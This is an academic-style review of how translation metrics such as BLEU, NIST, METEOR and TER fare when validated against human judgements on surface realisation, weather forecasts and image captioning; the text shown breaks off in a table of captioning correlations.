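# Does an evaluation metric that is valid for one text generation task stay valid for another? Evidence from image captioning, surface realisation and dialogue

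## What a valid metric is and what it would mean for validity to carry over

Natural language generation, broadly defined, is the writing of text by computer programs. Its best-known branch is machine translation. An evaluation metric is a procedure that scores a generated text, or a system that generates texts, without asking a human rater. Most metrics compare the generated text with a reference text that a person has written for the same input. Developers use metrics because human ratings are expensive and can take weeks to collect, and they trust a metric when studies have found that its scores agree with such ratings. A metric's validity is the degree to which its scores track the quality they stand in for. Ehud Reiter, in a 2018 review, likened metrics to the surrogate measures used in medical trials. Most of the early evidence of validity came from machine translation. Researchers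 then used the same metrics on other tasks, where the agreement with human ratings might not hold.

Three of those other tasks are surface realisation, image captioning and open-domain dialogue. In surface realisation, the program turns an abstract specification of a sentence into the sentence itself. If the specification gives a restaurant's name as Riverside, its food as French and its prices as low, the output might be "Riverside serves cheap French food." In image captioning, the input is a picture, such as one of a dog in mid-air above sand, and the output is a description, such as "A dog jumps for a frisbee on the beach." Open-domain dialogue is conversation with no fixed task. If a user writes "I got back from Lisbon last night", the program might answer "Was it warm there?", but hundreds of other answers would do as well. Gatt and Krahmer (2018), in *Survey of the State of the Art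 in Natural Language Generation*, remark that everybody agrees such systems should produce text, while their inputs range from semantic representations and tables of numbers to images and video.

### How word-overlap metrics work

*BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002), a paper from IBM, introduced the metric at the centre of this history. The researchers wanted a cheap substitute for human judges that developers could run after every change to a system. Their premise was that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human translation. BLEU measures closeness by counting the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that the generated text shares with one or more references.

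The basic quantity is precision, the share of the generated text's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Plain precision is easy to cheat. The output "the the the the the the the", scored against the reference "The cat is on the mat", has a single-word precision of 7/7, because every one of its words occurs in the reference. BLEU therefore clips the counts: a word earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in the reference, so the precision drops to 2/7. The same rule applies to longer sequences, and BLEU adds up the counts over the whole test set before dividing:

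$$p_n = \frac{\text{clipped n-gram matches in all generated sentences}}{\text{all n-grams in all generated sentences}}$$

Papineni and colleagues interpret single-word matches as a sign of adequacy (the text says the right thing) and longer matches as a sign of fluency (it is well-formed language). BLEU combines the precisions for sequences of one to four words into one score by taking their geometric mean. Precision falls roughly exponentially as the sequences get longer, so single-word precision would dominate an ordinary average.

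Precision has nothing to say about what a text leaves out. The two-word output "of the" has perfect precision, for single words and for word pairs, whenever a reference contains that phrase, however long the reference is. BLEU handles this with a brevity penalty. Let c be the total length of the generated texts and r the total length of the references, taking for each sentence the reference closest in length. Then

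$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4}\log p_n\right), \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Output that is a tenth too short loses about a tenth of its score, and output that is half the proper length loses nearly two thirds.

This arithmetic can score a false weather forecast well above a correct one. If a forecaster's reference text is "rain spreading from the west later", one program might produce "rain will spread from the west" and another "no rain from the west later". The score here counts only single words and word pairs. The correct forecast has four of its six words in the reference (rain, from, the, west) and two of its five word pairs ("from the", "the west"), so it scores √(4/6 × 2/5), or about 0.52. The false forecast has five of six words and three of five pairs, so it scores √(5/6 × 3/5),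 or about 0.71. Both are as long as the reference, so the brevity penalty is 1.

Other word-overlap metrics count matches differently. Banerjee and Lavie (2005) designed METEOR to fix weaknesses they saw in BLEU. It pairs up the words of the two texts one by one, accepting synonyms and words with the same stem as well as exact matches. It gives most weight to recall, the share of the reference's words that the output covers, and takes off up to half the score when the matched words lie in scattered pieces. ROUGE, a family of metrics that Chin-Yew Lin made for summaries, also centres on recall. Its variants count shared n-grams or measure the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

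*A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) defined translation edit rate (TER) as the smallest number of edits that turns the output into the reference, divided by the length of the reference. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word, or moves a block of words, and a lower rate is better. The NIST metric is closest to BLEU. *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* (Doddington, 2002) changed BLEU by giving rarer n-grams more weight, because they carry more information, replacing the geometric mean with an arithmetic one and softening the penalty for small differences in length.

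Here is what several of these metrics make of the two forecasts:

| Metric | "rain will spread from the west" (correct) | "no rain from the west later" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, sequences up to two words | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| BLEU, sequences up to four words | 0 | 0.54 |
| ROUGE, recall of single words | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| METEOR, 2005 version | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| TER (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.33 |

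METEOR closes the gap by matching "spread" with "spreading", but it only produces a tie because it penalises an unmatched "no" exactly as much as an unmatched "will". The zero in the second row comes from BLEU's geometric mean. The correct forecast shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so one of the four precisions is zero, which makes their product zero. Banerjee and Lavie complained that this can make BLEU scores for single sentences meaningless.

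Papineni and colleagues concede that a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses credit if every reference happens to read "economy of East Asia", but they argue that BLEU only has to match human judgement on average over a test set. They expect such losses to cancel out when systems are compared, provided that the metric treats all systems alike and the references come from several translators with different styles. This defence is reasonable, but it rests on the empirical assumption that the losses fall on all systems about equally. A system that paraphrases freely will lose more credit this way than one that sticks to stock phrases.

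An experiment by Snover and colleagues lets us estimate how much the accidental wording of references affects a score. They took 100 Arabic sentences that two systems had translated into English. Measured against four ordinary references, the outputs needed 49.6 edits per hundred words. Annotators then corrected each output, changing as little as they could while making it fluent and true to the meaning of the references. Measured against these corrected versions, the outputs needed 33.5 edits per hundred words. So about a third of the apparent errors were acceptable differences in wording.

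### How researchers validate a metric

Because a metric can go this wrong on single sentences, researchers have to test its validity experimentally. In a validation study, they score the same texts or systems with the metric and with human judges, then measure how well the two sets of scores agree. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (Wei, 2019) sets out the procedure, borrowing heavily from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs such a study every year.

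The researchers choose a set of inputs and run several systems on them. Wei advises using at least five, mixing simple baselines with the best systems available and covering different technical approaches. Human raters then judge the outputs. In the method that WMT adopted in 2017, crowd workers rate each output on a slider. Because some workers are stricter than others, the researchers convert each mark into its distance from that worker's own average. An output's human score is the average of these adjusted marks over many workers. To decide how many workers they need, the researchers collect about a hundred marks for each of a few outputs and check how quickly the average settles. Finally, they compute the metric's scores and correlate them with the human scores.

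The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. If $x_i$ is the metric's score for item i and $y_i$ the human score, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Pearson correlation lies between −1 and 1, and equals 1 when the points fall exactly on a rising straight line. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores, so it measures only how closely the two lists agree on the order of the items. Kendall correlation is the share of item pairs that both lists order the same way, minus the share that they order in opposite ways.

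The choice of correlation coefficient can greatly affect how valid a metric appears. For eleven systems that translated German into English at WMT in 2017, Wei reports a Pearson correlation of 0.923 between BLEU and the human scores, but a Kendall correlation of 0.564. Eleven systems make 55 pairs, and a Kendall correlation of 0.564 means that BLEU ordered 43 pairs as the raters did and 12 the other way round. A developer who used BLEU to pick the better of two of these systems would have picked the worse one more than a fifth of the time.

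The items in the lists can be whole systems or single texts. System-level correlation measures agreement over the average scores of systems, and segment-level correlation measures agreement over single texts, usually sentences. The two can differ greatly. For translation into English, Wei reports system-level correlations above 0.9 for BLEU but segment-level correlations below 0.5. Banerjee and Lavie found a similar gap for METEOR. On seven systems that had translated 920 Chinese sentences, its system-level correlation with human ratings was 0.964, against 0.817 for BLEU. Its segment-level correlation was 0.331 on the Chinese data and 0.347 on a similar Arabic set.

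Part of the reason is that averaging over hundreds of sentences removes much of the noise in single scores. A metric may also be sensitive to only part of the range of quality. Wei divided Chinese-to-English translations into thirds by human score and found that sentence-level BLEU mostly separated the good third from the rest, while its scores for the bad and average thirds overlapped heavily. One bad translation left a person's name in Chinese characters and translated only the word "wrote". It scored 0.707 because the reference was just the name and that word. A good paraphrase of a sentence about closing two factories scored 0.066.

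Within a single task, a metric can be valid for one use and nearly useless for another. Choosing between two systems requires system-level agreement, while filtering out bad sentences or training a system on the scores requires segment-level agreement. This difference remains with newer evaluators. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) reports that large language models did well at the system level, but older reference-based metrics beat them at the segment level.

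### The evidence on which translation accepted BLEU

The original validation of BLEU was small. Papineni and colleagues compared five sets of translations of Chinese news into English, three by commercial programs and two by people, one a native speaker of English and the other a native speaker of neither language. On about 500 sentences with two references each, the programs' BLEU scores were 0.053, 0.083 and 0.093, and the people's were 0.193 and 0.257. Twenty raters, none of them professional translators, then marked the five translations of a random subset of the sentences, 250 translations in all, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ten were native speakers of English who judged only readability and fluency, and ten were bilingual native speakers of Chinese living in the United States. The Pearson correlation between BLEU and the average marks was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the bilinguals.

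These figures are striking, but they rest on five points, the smallest number that Wei considers acceptable, and two of the five were humans far ahead of the machines. A gap like that strongly affects a Pearson correlation. If we swap the BLEU scores of the best and worst programs in the list above, so that the three programs are in exactly the wrong order, the Pearson correlation between the original and altered lists is still 0.945, while the Kendall correlation is 0.4. BLEU actually put the three programs in the same order as the English-speaking raters did, including two that the raters scored only 0.114 of a mark apart. This is better evidence for the metric than the famous 0.99 correlation, though it covers only three programs.

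Doddington soon ran a broader test on output from evaluations by the American defence research agency DARPA, which covered French, Spanish and Japanese in 1994 and Chinese in 2001. For machine systems, BLEU's correlation with ratings of adequacy and fluency was above 0.9 in every case except fluency on the Japanese data. The Japanese systems were close in quality, so there was little difference for any metric to detect. The correlation was much lower for professional translators of the Chinese texts. Their translations varied in quality about as much as the machine ones, so a narrow range of quality cannot explain this result. Doddington suggested that good translations differ in subtler ways, which n-gram counts do not capture well. If that is right, the evidence supported using BLEU to tell weak translation systems apart, but gave some reason to doubt that it would keep agreeing with human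 ratings as systems improved.

Translation researchers kept checking their metrics on steadily better data. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) uses ratings from WMT's 2024 study that cover 21 to 26 systems and 722 to 998 segments for each of three language pairs.

### The transfer question

Papineni and colleagues ended the paper that introduced BLEU by noting that translation and summarisation both generate text from a textual context. On that basis, they said they believed BLEU could be adapted to summarisation "or similar NLG tasks", but they did not test this. Lin and Hovy soon did, in *Automatic Evaluation of Summaries Using N-gram Co-occurrence Statistics*. They found that counts of shared single words agreed surprisingly well with human ratings of summaries, but that applying BLEU's own procedure directly did not always give good results.

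BLEU's formula compares strings of words and doesn't refer to translation, so it can score a caption, a restaurant description or a chat reply as readily as a translated sentence. Whether the score is meaningful depends on facts outside the formula. A validation study measures the correlation r(m; I, S, R, H, Q) between a metric m and human judgements, for a particular population of inputs (I), systems (S), reference texts (R), raters (H) and quality criteria (Q). Moving from translation to another task can change all five. The transfer question is whether a metric with a high r on the source task, where researchers validated it, also has a high r on the target task. Validity has carried over for a given use if a study on the target task would find enough agreement for that use, at the level (system or segment) the use requires.

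In translation, the input sentence settles nearly everything the output should say. A photograph leaves a caption writer more choice, since one caption may mention the dog and the frisbee, another the beach and the weather, and both may be right. Even within translation, a change of inputs can affect how raters rank programs. When Doddington split the Chinese texts by source, into two newswires and transcripts of radio broadcasts, the raters' rankings of the same six programs agreed only loosely from one source to another.

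The systems being scored can also differ between tasks. Researchers have built surface realisers from both hand-written grammars and statistical models, whereas the three programs in BLEU's first study were all off-the-shelf translation products. Wei notes that BLEU is known to correlate poorly with human judgement on rule-based translation systems, and that correlations rose when studies left those systems out. A rule-based program may choose correct wording that the references rarely contain, which lowers its score because BLEU counts matches with the references.

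**Reference texts.** Different people's translations of a sentence vary in wording but share the same content, whereas their replies to a remark also vary in content. If the recorded reply to the traveller back from Lisbon is "Welcome home!", then "Was it warm there?" is also an acceptable reply, but it shares no words with the reference and scores zero on every overlap metric. Matching stems or synonyms does not help, because the two replies have different meanings.

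Different tasks need different raters, and who the raters are affects what they notice. A rater who compares a translation with its source has to know both languages, while anyone who can see the photograph can check a caption. In BLEU's original study, monolingual English raters scored a native English speaker's translations clearly above those of another human translator, but bilingual raters could not tell the two apart. Papineni and colleagues took this to mean that the bilinguals attended more to adequacy than to fluency.

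Translation studies have mostly judged quality by adequacy and fluency. In dialogue, the criterion may be whether a reply is appropriate or gives the other person anything to respond to, and a fluent "I don't know" can fail on both counts. Soricut and Brill (2004), in *A Unified Framework for Automatic Evaluation using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*, tested a family of n-gram metrics on translation, summarisation and question answering. The metric that best fitted the human evaluations depended on the task and on the guidelines the raters had followed.

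Judged by these five, the three target tasks differ in how far they are from translation. Surface realisation looks closest, since its specification fixes the content of the sentence and raters can judge adequacy and fluency much as they do for translation. Captioning leaves open what to mention, and researchers later built metrics specifically for it, such as CIDEr and SPICE. Dialogue is furthest away, because even a perfect reply may have nothing in common with the reference. BLEU and its relatives should therefore do best on surface realisation, which is also where researchers tested the transfer early.

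## Translation metrics applied to surface realisation and weather reports, 2000 to 2010

Developers of text generators had traditionally tested their programs on people, which was slow and expensive. *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics for Automatically Evaluating…* (Reiter and Belz, 2009) describes a trial of a program that wrote personalised letters to smokers. The researchers sent letters to 2,000 people and measured how many quit, which took 20 months and cost £75,000. BLEU cost almost nothing by comparison, and from about 2002 some generation researchers used it too.

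Surface realisers were the obvious candidates for translation metrics because a corpus supplies the reference sentences. A developer can parse a newspaper sentence, give the parse to the realiser as input and compare the output with the original sentence. The parse also fixes the content and often the vocabulary, so a realiser has fewer acceptable outputs than a complete generation system.

*Evaluation Metrics for Generation* (Bangalore, Rambow and Whittaker, 2000) is an early validation study of a realiser, and predates BLEU. The realiser, which was still in development, received the words of a sentence, with information about which word depended on which, and had to put them in order. The researchers scored its output by counting the words to insert, delete or replace, dividing by the length of the original sentence and subtracting the result from 1. For "There was no cost estimate for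 the second phase", a baseline model produced "There was estimate for phase the second no cost", which takes five edits for nine words and so scores 0.44.

To check such scores, they wrote variants of six newspaper sentences and asked ten researchers at AT&T how easy each was to understand. The ratings had a correlation of 0.08 with the edit score, or 0.23 when a moved word counted as one error. Two further metrics used the sentence's grammatical tree and counted errors separately within each group of a word and its dependents. Their correlations with the ratings were 0.51 and 0.48. The study used only 24 variants, some of them designed to make the metrics disagree, so the figures are a poor guide to real output. They do suggest that where a word moves matters, as well as how many words move.

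Bangalore and colleagues conceded that their metrics would penalise other good ways of expressing the same input, but argued that this matters less for a program meant to imitate a corpus. Their argument is reasonable for that kind of program, though a developer who wants texts that readers like still needs evidence from readers.

### Paraphrases and weather forecasts

In 2005 Amanda Stent, Matthew Marge and Mohit Singhai tested BLEU, NIST and other metrics on English paraphrases produced by a program trained on a corpus. *Further Meta-Evaluation of Broad-Coverage Surface Realization* (Espinosa, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2010) reports that the metrics correlated moderately with human ratings of adequacy, but weakly or even negatively with ratings of fluency. The only reference was the input sentence, so a program that returned its input unchanged would have earned a perfect BLEU score. Reiter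 and Belz therefore wonder whether the metrics mostly measured how little the program had changed. Raters find a near-copy adequate because it keeps the input's meaning, but they do not necessarily find it more fluent than a freer paraphrase.

Reiter and Belz's own experiments gave more or less the opposite result. They used short descriptions of the wind for offshore oil rigs, such as "SSW 16-20 gradually backing SSE then falling variable 4-8 by late evening". At the time, this was the only domain in which they could get several programs that did the same job with different techniques. One program, SumTime, used hand-written rules, and some forecast users preferred its texts to those of human forecasters. Others had learned from a corpus of human forecasts, including one they call greedy, which took the most probable option at every step.

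One experiment tested only language, so all the programs expressed the same content. Nine experienced readers of weather forecasts and 21 other people rated texts on a single scale for readability, clarity and general appropriateness. Three meteorologists produced the references by rewriting the human forecasts for the same dates. Across five programs, the experienced readers' ratings correlated at 0.84 with NIST and 0.70 with BLEU. When the original human forecasts were included, the correlations fell to 0.53 and 0.46. The metrics scored those forecasts far above everything else because the references were rewrites of them, but the experienced readers ranked them third.

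The other experiment assessed language and content separately. Fourteen new experienced readers saw the raw weather data and gave each text one mark for clarity and one for accuracy. This time the meteorologists wrote the references directly from the data. Two of the six programs, the full version of SumTime and a simple template procedure that the researchers carried out by hand, also selected the content to report. Over the six programs and the human forecasts, NIST correlated at 0.70 with clarity and −0.12 with accuracy, and BLEU at 0.58 and −0.28.

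The negative correlations come largely from the two programs that chose their own content, SumTime and the template procedure. Readers rated SumTime the most accurate, but it ranked fifth of seven on BLEU. They rated the template procedure second for accuracy, but it ranked last on all five metrics. For one date, SumTime described the wind as backing "WSW by late afternoon and SSW by midnight", where one meteorologist had written only "backing SW later". Correct detail that the references lack lowers a text's BLEU score. Without these two programs, BLEU's correlation with accuracy rises to 0.50, which is not statistically significant, and its correlation with clarity rises to 0.86. There had been little reason to test for this problem in translation, because a translator does not normally decide what to say.

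It is a serious weakness, because readers seem to care more about content than readability. In an earlier evaluation of SumTime, readers sometimes found one forecast easier to read and another more accurate. They judged the more accurate one better overall in 55% of these cases and the more readable one in 18%.

The metrics were also biased on language. *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of NLG Systems* (Belz and Reiter, 2006), an earlier report of the experiment that covered only language, found that every metric ranked the greedy generator above the SumTime version with fixed content, while both groups of people ranked SumTime higher. The forecasters had written "later" 837 times in the corpus and "by midnight" 184 times. SumTime used "by midnight" because its developers sometimes chose a phrase they thought better for readers over the most common one, and forecast readers dislike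 "later" in this sense. Metrics that compare output with forecasters' texts favour the phrases forecasters usually write, which may not suit readers.

Each of these correlations is based on five to seven data points. Reiter and Belz calculated that none would be significant after a strict correction for the number of metrics tried. They believed the correlations were real, but asked for larger experiments to confirm them. They also expected the findings to extend only to other short, simple and repetitive texts.

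### German sentences with few errors

*Correlating Human and Automatic Evaluation of a German Surface Realiser* (Cahill, 2009) compared metrics with human judgements on single sentences instead of system averages, and in German, which has freer word order than English. In the realiser it studied, a hand-written grammar lists the possible sentences for an input, almost all of them grammatical, and a statistical model picks one. The judgements came from 24 native speakers in experiments reported in *Human evaluation of a German surface realisation ranker* (Cahill and Forst, 2009).

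In a ranking task, the speakers ordered three versions of each of 44 sentences: the original from the corpus, the realiser's choice and the choice of a simpler model. All six metrics agreed with the speakers about equally well, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.64. These correlations are inflated because the original was also the reference, so every metric automatically gave it a perfect score, and the speakers mostly put it first, at an average rank of 1.4. When the speakers put the original first, a metric that ordered the other two versions at random would have a Spearman correlation of 1 half the time and 0.5 the other half, or 0.75 on average.

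The metrics did worse on a second task. The speakers rated the naturalness of the realiser's choice for 52 sentences on a scale from 1 to 5, and the original was no longer among the texts they judged. BLEU's correlation with these ratings was 0.10 and TER's was practically zero. General Text Matcher (GTM), which counts matching words and gives less weight to their order than BLEU does, had the highest correlation, at 0.42, and was the only string metric whose correlation was statistically significant. Cahill also compared automatic parses of the sentences instead of their words, much as Bangalore and colleagues had used trees, but the correlation was only 0.29. She noted that parsers for German were less accurate than those for English.

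The average mark was 3.92, so the sentences contained hardly any errors and the metrics had to distinguish natural sentences from slightly awkward ones. The speakers also accepted a fair amount of variation in word order, as Cahill and Forst had found. Some changes in word order therefore lowered a sentence's metric score without making it less natural.

### English newspaper sentences

Espinosa and colleagues ran a much larger test on English. They collected 2,114 versions of 305 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Two realisers produced 1,628 of the versions: OpenCCG, which took its grammar from an annotated corpus, and XLE, which had a hand-built one. The other 486 came from a program that replaced nouns and verbs with WordNet synonyms.

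Two judges compared each version with the original sentence and rated its adequacy and fluency on five-point scales. They also repaired every version they found imperfect. One output began "It weren't clear" and ended "if Georgia Gulf again spurns them", where the original had "spurns them again". The judges corrected the verb and left "again" where the realiser had put it.

The researchers then scored the outputs with seven metrics, using the original sentence as the only reference. TERP is an extended TER that also matches stems, synonyms and paraphrases, and TERPA is a version of TERP tuned to fit adequacy ratings of translations. The table gives Spearman correlations over the 1,628 realiser outputs. Positive values mean agreement with the judges, even for metrics that are error rates.

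| Metric | Adequacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| TER | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| TERP | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| BLEU | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| TERPA | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| METEOR | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| NIST | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| GTM | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| BLEU against the judges' repairs | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| TER against the judges' repairs | 0.62 | 0.75 |

These are good results for single sentences. When the researchers averaged adequacy and fluency into one score, TER correlated with it at 0.69 and BLEU at 0.68, while the two judges' scores correlated at 0.82. The higher figures for repaired references should be given less weight, because the people who wrote the repairs also gave the ratings. TER measured against such repairs, called human-targeted TER, is also only partly automatic.

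Improvements made to TER for translation did not help on realiser output. TERP had clearly outperformed TER on translations, but the two performed almost equally on realiser output. Espinosa and colleagues suggest that matching synonyms and paraphrases is less useful when most of the variation is in syntax. TERPA did slightly worse than plain TER even on adequacy, the criterion for which its developers had tuned it.

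For comparison, they cite a 2007 translation study by Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues, in which BLEU correlated at 0.69 with adequacy and 0.72 with fluency, and METEOR at 0.70 and 0.72. They think the realisation figures may be lower because the outputs are better, which leaves subtler differences for the metrics to detect. That may be right, but they do not state whether the translation figures compare whole systems or single sentences. Correlations at those two levels can differ widely, so a gap of about a tenth for BLEU is weak evidence that it is less valid for surface realisation than for translation.

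The metrics were less reliable for comparing systems. Espinosa and colleagues defined seven systems, five of them configurations of OpenCCG and two of XLE. Of the 21 possible pairs, only five differed significantly in human ratings. NIST, METEOR and GTM ordered four of the five correctly, and BLEU and TERPA ordered three. TER and TERP, which had agreed best with the judges on the fluency of single sentences, ordered only two correctly, slightly fewer than expected by chance. Five pairs are too few to rank the metrics, but a developer could not have relied on TER here. The researchers advised consulting several metrics, especially when comparing different realisers.

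### Acceptable changes of word order

TERP is an error rate, so lower scores are better. To find out where it went wrong, the researchers examined the 50 sentences on which its ranking of the versions differed most from the judges'. They noted 72 causes, sometimes more than one for a sentence. Differences in word order accounted for 36, and adverbs were the most common source of these. Punctuation accounted for 17 and agreement errors such as "we needs" for 14.

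| Version, after "We need to clarify" | Fluency | TERP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly what is wrong with it | 5 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| exactly what 's wrong with it | 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| what , exactly , is wrong with it | 5 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| what is wrong with it exactly | 4.5 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| what exactly , is wrong with it | 4 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| what , exactly is wrong with it | 4 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
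| exactly what is wrong with it (with "We needs") | 3 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

BLEU gives its highest scores to the two versions with a stray comma, because the comma breaks the match with the reference in only one place. Moving "exactly" breaks the match in two places, at the adverb's old position and its new one. The judges, however, considered the moved adverb perfect and the comma a fault. TERP counts either change as one edit and adds almost no penalty for "needs", which has the same stem as "need". BLEU correctly ranks the agreement error last.

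Adjusting the penalties cannot fully solve this problem while there is only one reference. "We need to clarify what is wrong with exactly it" is not acceptable English, but it gets the same scores as the perfect version in the first row. Both differ from the reference by one moved word, so both have a TER of 0.10. Both also keep six of the reference's nine word pairs, four of its eight three-word sequences and two of its seven four-word sequences, so both have a BLEU score of 0.56. A native speaker knows from grammar where else "exactly" can go, but these metrics only compare the output with the reference, which shows one acceptable position.

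English verbs of giving cause similar problems. One original sentence ended with a woman who "gave the answers to students", and a realiser produced "gave students the answers", which is equally good. Matching the original takes two edits, because "students" has moved and "to" has gone. The ungrammatical "gave the answers students" needs only one edit and shares more word sequences with the original, so both TER and BLEU give it a better score. Espinosa and colleagues found that the metrics do not generally rank such pairs correctly. TERP did handle one example better than BLEU. A realiser had turned "gave Mitsui access to a high-tech medical product" into a sentence ending "to Mitsui", and TERP could count the movement of a whole phrase directly.

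More references would help if they included the order a realiser chose. Stent and colleagues recommended using several, but doubted that even three or four would capture all the acceptable variation.

### Why the studies disagree

The four studies appear inconsistent when compared. The table gives BLEU's correlations where figures are available. These come from Reiter and Belz's experiment with separate marks, Cahill's naturalness task, and Espinosa and colleagues' realiser outputs.

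| Study | Texts | References | Adequacy or accuracy | Fluency, clarity or naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stent and colleagues | English paraphrases | 1 | moderate | little or inverse |
| Reiter and Belz | English wind forecasts | 3 | −0.28 | 0.58 |
| Cahill | German sentences | 1 | not measured | 0.10 |
| Espinosa and colleagues | English news sentences | 1 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because Reiter and Belz correlated averages over whole systems, while both Cahill and Espinosa and colleagues correlated scores for single sentences. Language cannot be the main explanation, because the results of the three English studies also differ. German's freer word order may well have lowered Cahill's correlations, but her sentences also contained almost no errors, and her data cannot separate the two effects.

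The synonym substitutions in Espinosa and colleagues' data offer some evidence that BLEU's correlation with fluency can fall without any change of language when nearly every text is fluent. The substitutions were in English, with the same judges and the same kind of reference as the realiser outputs, and their average fluency was 4.71 out of 5. BLEU's correlation with fluency on them was only 0.21. Its correlation with adequacy was also low, at 0.14, even though the substitutions often damaged the meaning, as when "wage floor" became "wage story", and their average adequacy was lower than that of the realiser outputs. Replacing one word reduces overlap with the reference by about the same amount whether the new word fits or not, so BLEU's correlation with human judgements depends on the kind of change as well as the quality of the texts.

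The choice of criterion does not explain the pattern by itself either. Stent and colleagues found that metrics agreed with human ratings of meaning but agreed little with ratings of language, Reiter and Belz found the reverse, and Espinosa and colleagues found agreement on both. What the raters saw may matter more. Espinosa and colleagues' judges rated adequacy against the same sentence that the metrics used as a reference, while Reiter and Belz's readers rated accuracy against weather data and never saw the references. A metric can more easily agree with people who are comparing the same two texts, but none of the studies varied what the raters saw while keeping everything else the same.

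The number of references does not account for the results either, since the study with the strongest agreement on both criteria used only one. Belz and Reiter first reported their weather results with references from two meteorologists, and references from a third were added later. For the same five programs and the same expert ratings, the extra references lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.79 to 0.70, while NIST's hardly moved. In the published example, the third meteorologist changed only "4-8" to "04-08" in the original forecast. If that was typical, the new references mainly gave more weight to the wording of the corpus, which already had too much influence on the metric scores. With only five programs, this is weak evidence against the idea that more references always make a metric more valid.

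Translation metrics seem to become much less trustworthy when a program has to choose what to say. The best evidence for this from the decade comes from Reiter and Belz. When they left out the two programs that chose what to report, BLEU's correlation with accuracy rose from −0.28 to 0.50, with the same readers, references and criterion. However, only five programs remained, and the two left out may have differed from the rest in other ways.

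## Borrowed and purpose-built metrics in image captioning, 2013 to 2017

Every captioning system must choose what to mention, and Reiter and Belz's weather study had found metrics least trustworthy when programs made that choice. Researchers still scored captions with BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR because they thought of captioning as translating an image into text, or as summarising it. Kilickaya, Erdem and colleagues (2016), in *Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning*, note that neural captioning systems were also modelled on translation. These systems encoded an image as numbers and decoded the numbers into a sentence, much as a neural translation system does with a source sentence.

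Image description is only loosely comparable to translation. *Comparing Automatic Evaluation Measures for Image Description* (Elliott and Keller, 2014) suggests that a source text gives a translator a framework of words and meanings to work within. Someone describing a photograph has no words to start from and must choose what to mention. For one photograph of a football match, somebody wrote "Football players gathering to contest something to collaborating officials", while a reference read "A football player in red and white is holding both hands up". Human judges gave the first caption full marks, but its METEOR score was low because the two writers had described different things.

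People also word the same content differently. "A man is attempting a stunt with a bicycle" was another caption with full marks and a low METEOR score. Its reference, "Bmx biker jumps off of ramp", uses a more specific noun for the rider and shares no words with the caption. *Framing Image Description as a Ranking Task* (Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier, 2013) prints this reference alongside four other people's captions of the same photograph. One of these begins "A man is doing tricks on a bicycle" and ends "in front of a crowd", and it contains six of the nine words in the stunt caption. A good caption's score therefore depends heavily on who wrote the references.

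A simple model shows how much extra references can help. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, describe a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, most of them with five captions each. They assume that anyone who sees a given object will use a given word for it with probability p, independently of other people. A caption may use such a word correctly and still find it in none of its k references, which happens with probability

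$$(1-p)^k$$

Chen and colleagues collected 40 references for 5,000 of the images because earlier work had found that metric scores often match human judgments more closely when there are more references. Nearly everyone who sees an elephant writes "elephant", but people use words like "bright" inconsistently. If one person in five would use a word, a set of five references will lack it about a third of the time, and a set of 40 almost never will.

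### Borrowed metrics on two sets of captions

Hodosh and colleagues had their systems choose captions from a pool of 1,000 written by people, so that they would not have to judge the captions' language. Their collection, Flickr8K, has 8,000 photographs, mostly of people and dogs. Twenty-one native speakers marked the chosen captions from 1 (unrelated to the image) to 4 (no errors), with three people marking each caption. They compared these marks with BLEU and ROUGE scores for single words only, because the caption shared a two-word sequence with the references in just 3.5% of all possible pairings of a test image with a caption.

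From scores on single captions, they concluded that BLEU and ROUGE correlated poorly with human judgement and that developers should not automate the evaluation of caption generators. Scores averaged over whole systems agreed much better with the judges. Both metrics ranked five systems and a random baseline in the same order as the judges did, apart from one tie. However, the differences between the best systems were small, and it is easy to tell a working system from random choice.

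Elliott and Keller measured segment-level correlation for five metrics on two data sets. They took 5,822 captions from Flickr8K, each with three expert ratings and five references. The second set, from their own earlier work, contained descriptions of 101 photographs of people doing things, with three references per image. Four versions of a template-based program had generated the descriptions, and crowd workers had rated each one from 1 to 5, giving about 2,040 ratings. The table shows Spearman correlations with the correctness ratings, with the sign of TER reversed so that positive values mean agreement.

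| Metric | Flickr8K, human-written captions | Machine-generated descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.524 | 0.233 |
| ROUGE-SU4 | 0.435 | 0.188 |
| BLEU, up to four words, smoothed | 0.429 | 0.177 |
| BLEU, single words | 0.345 | 0.097 |
| TER | 0.279 | 0.044 |

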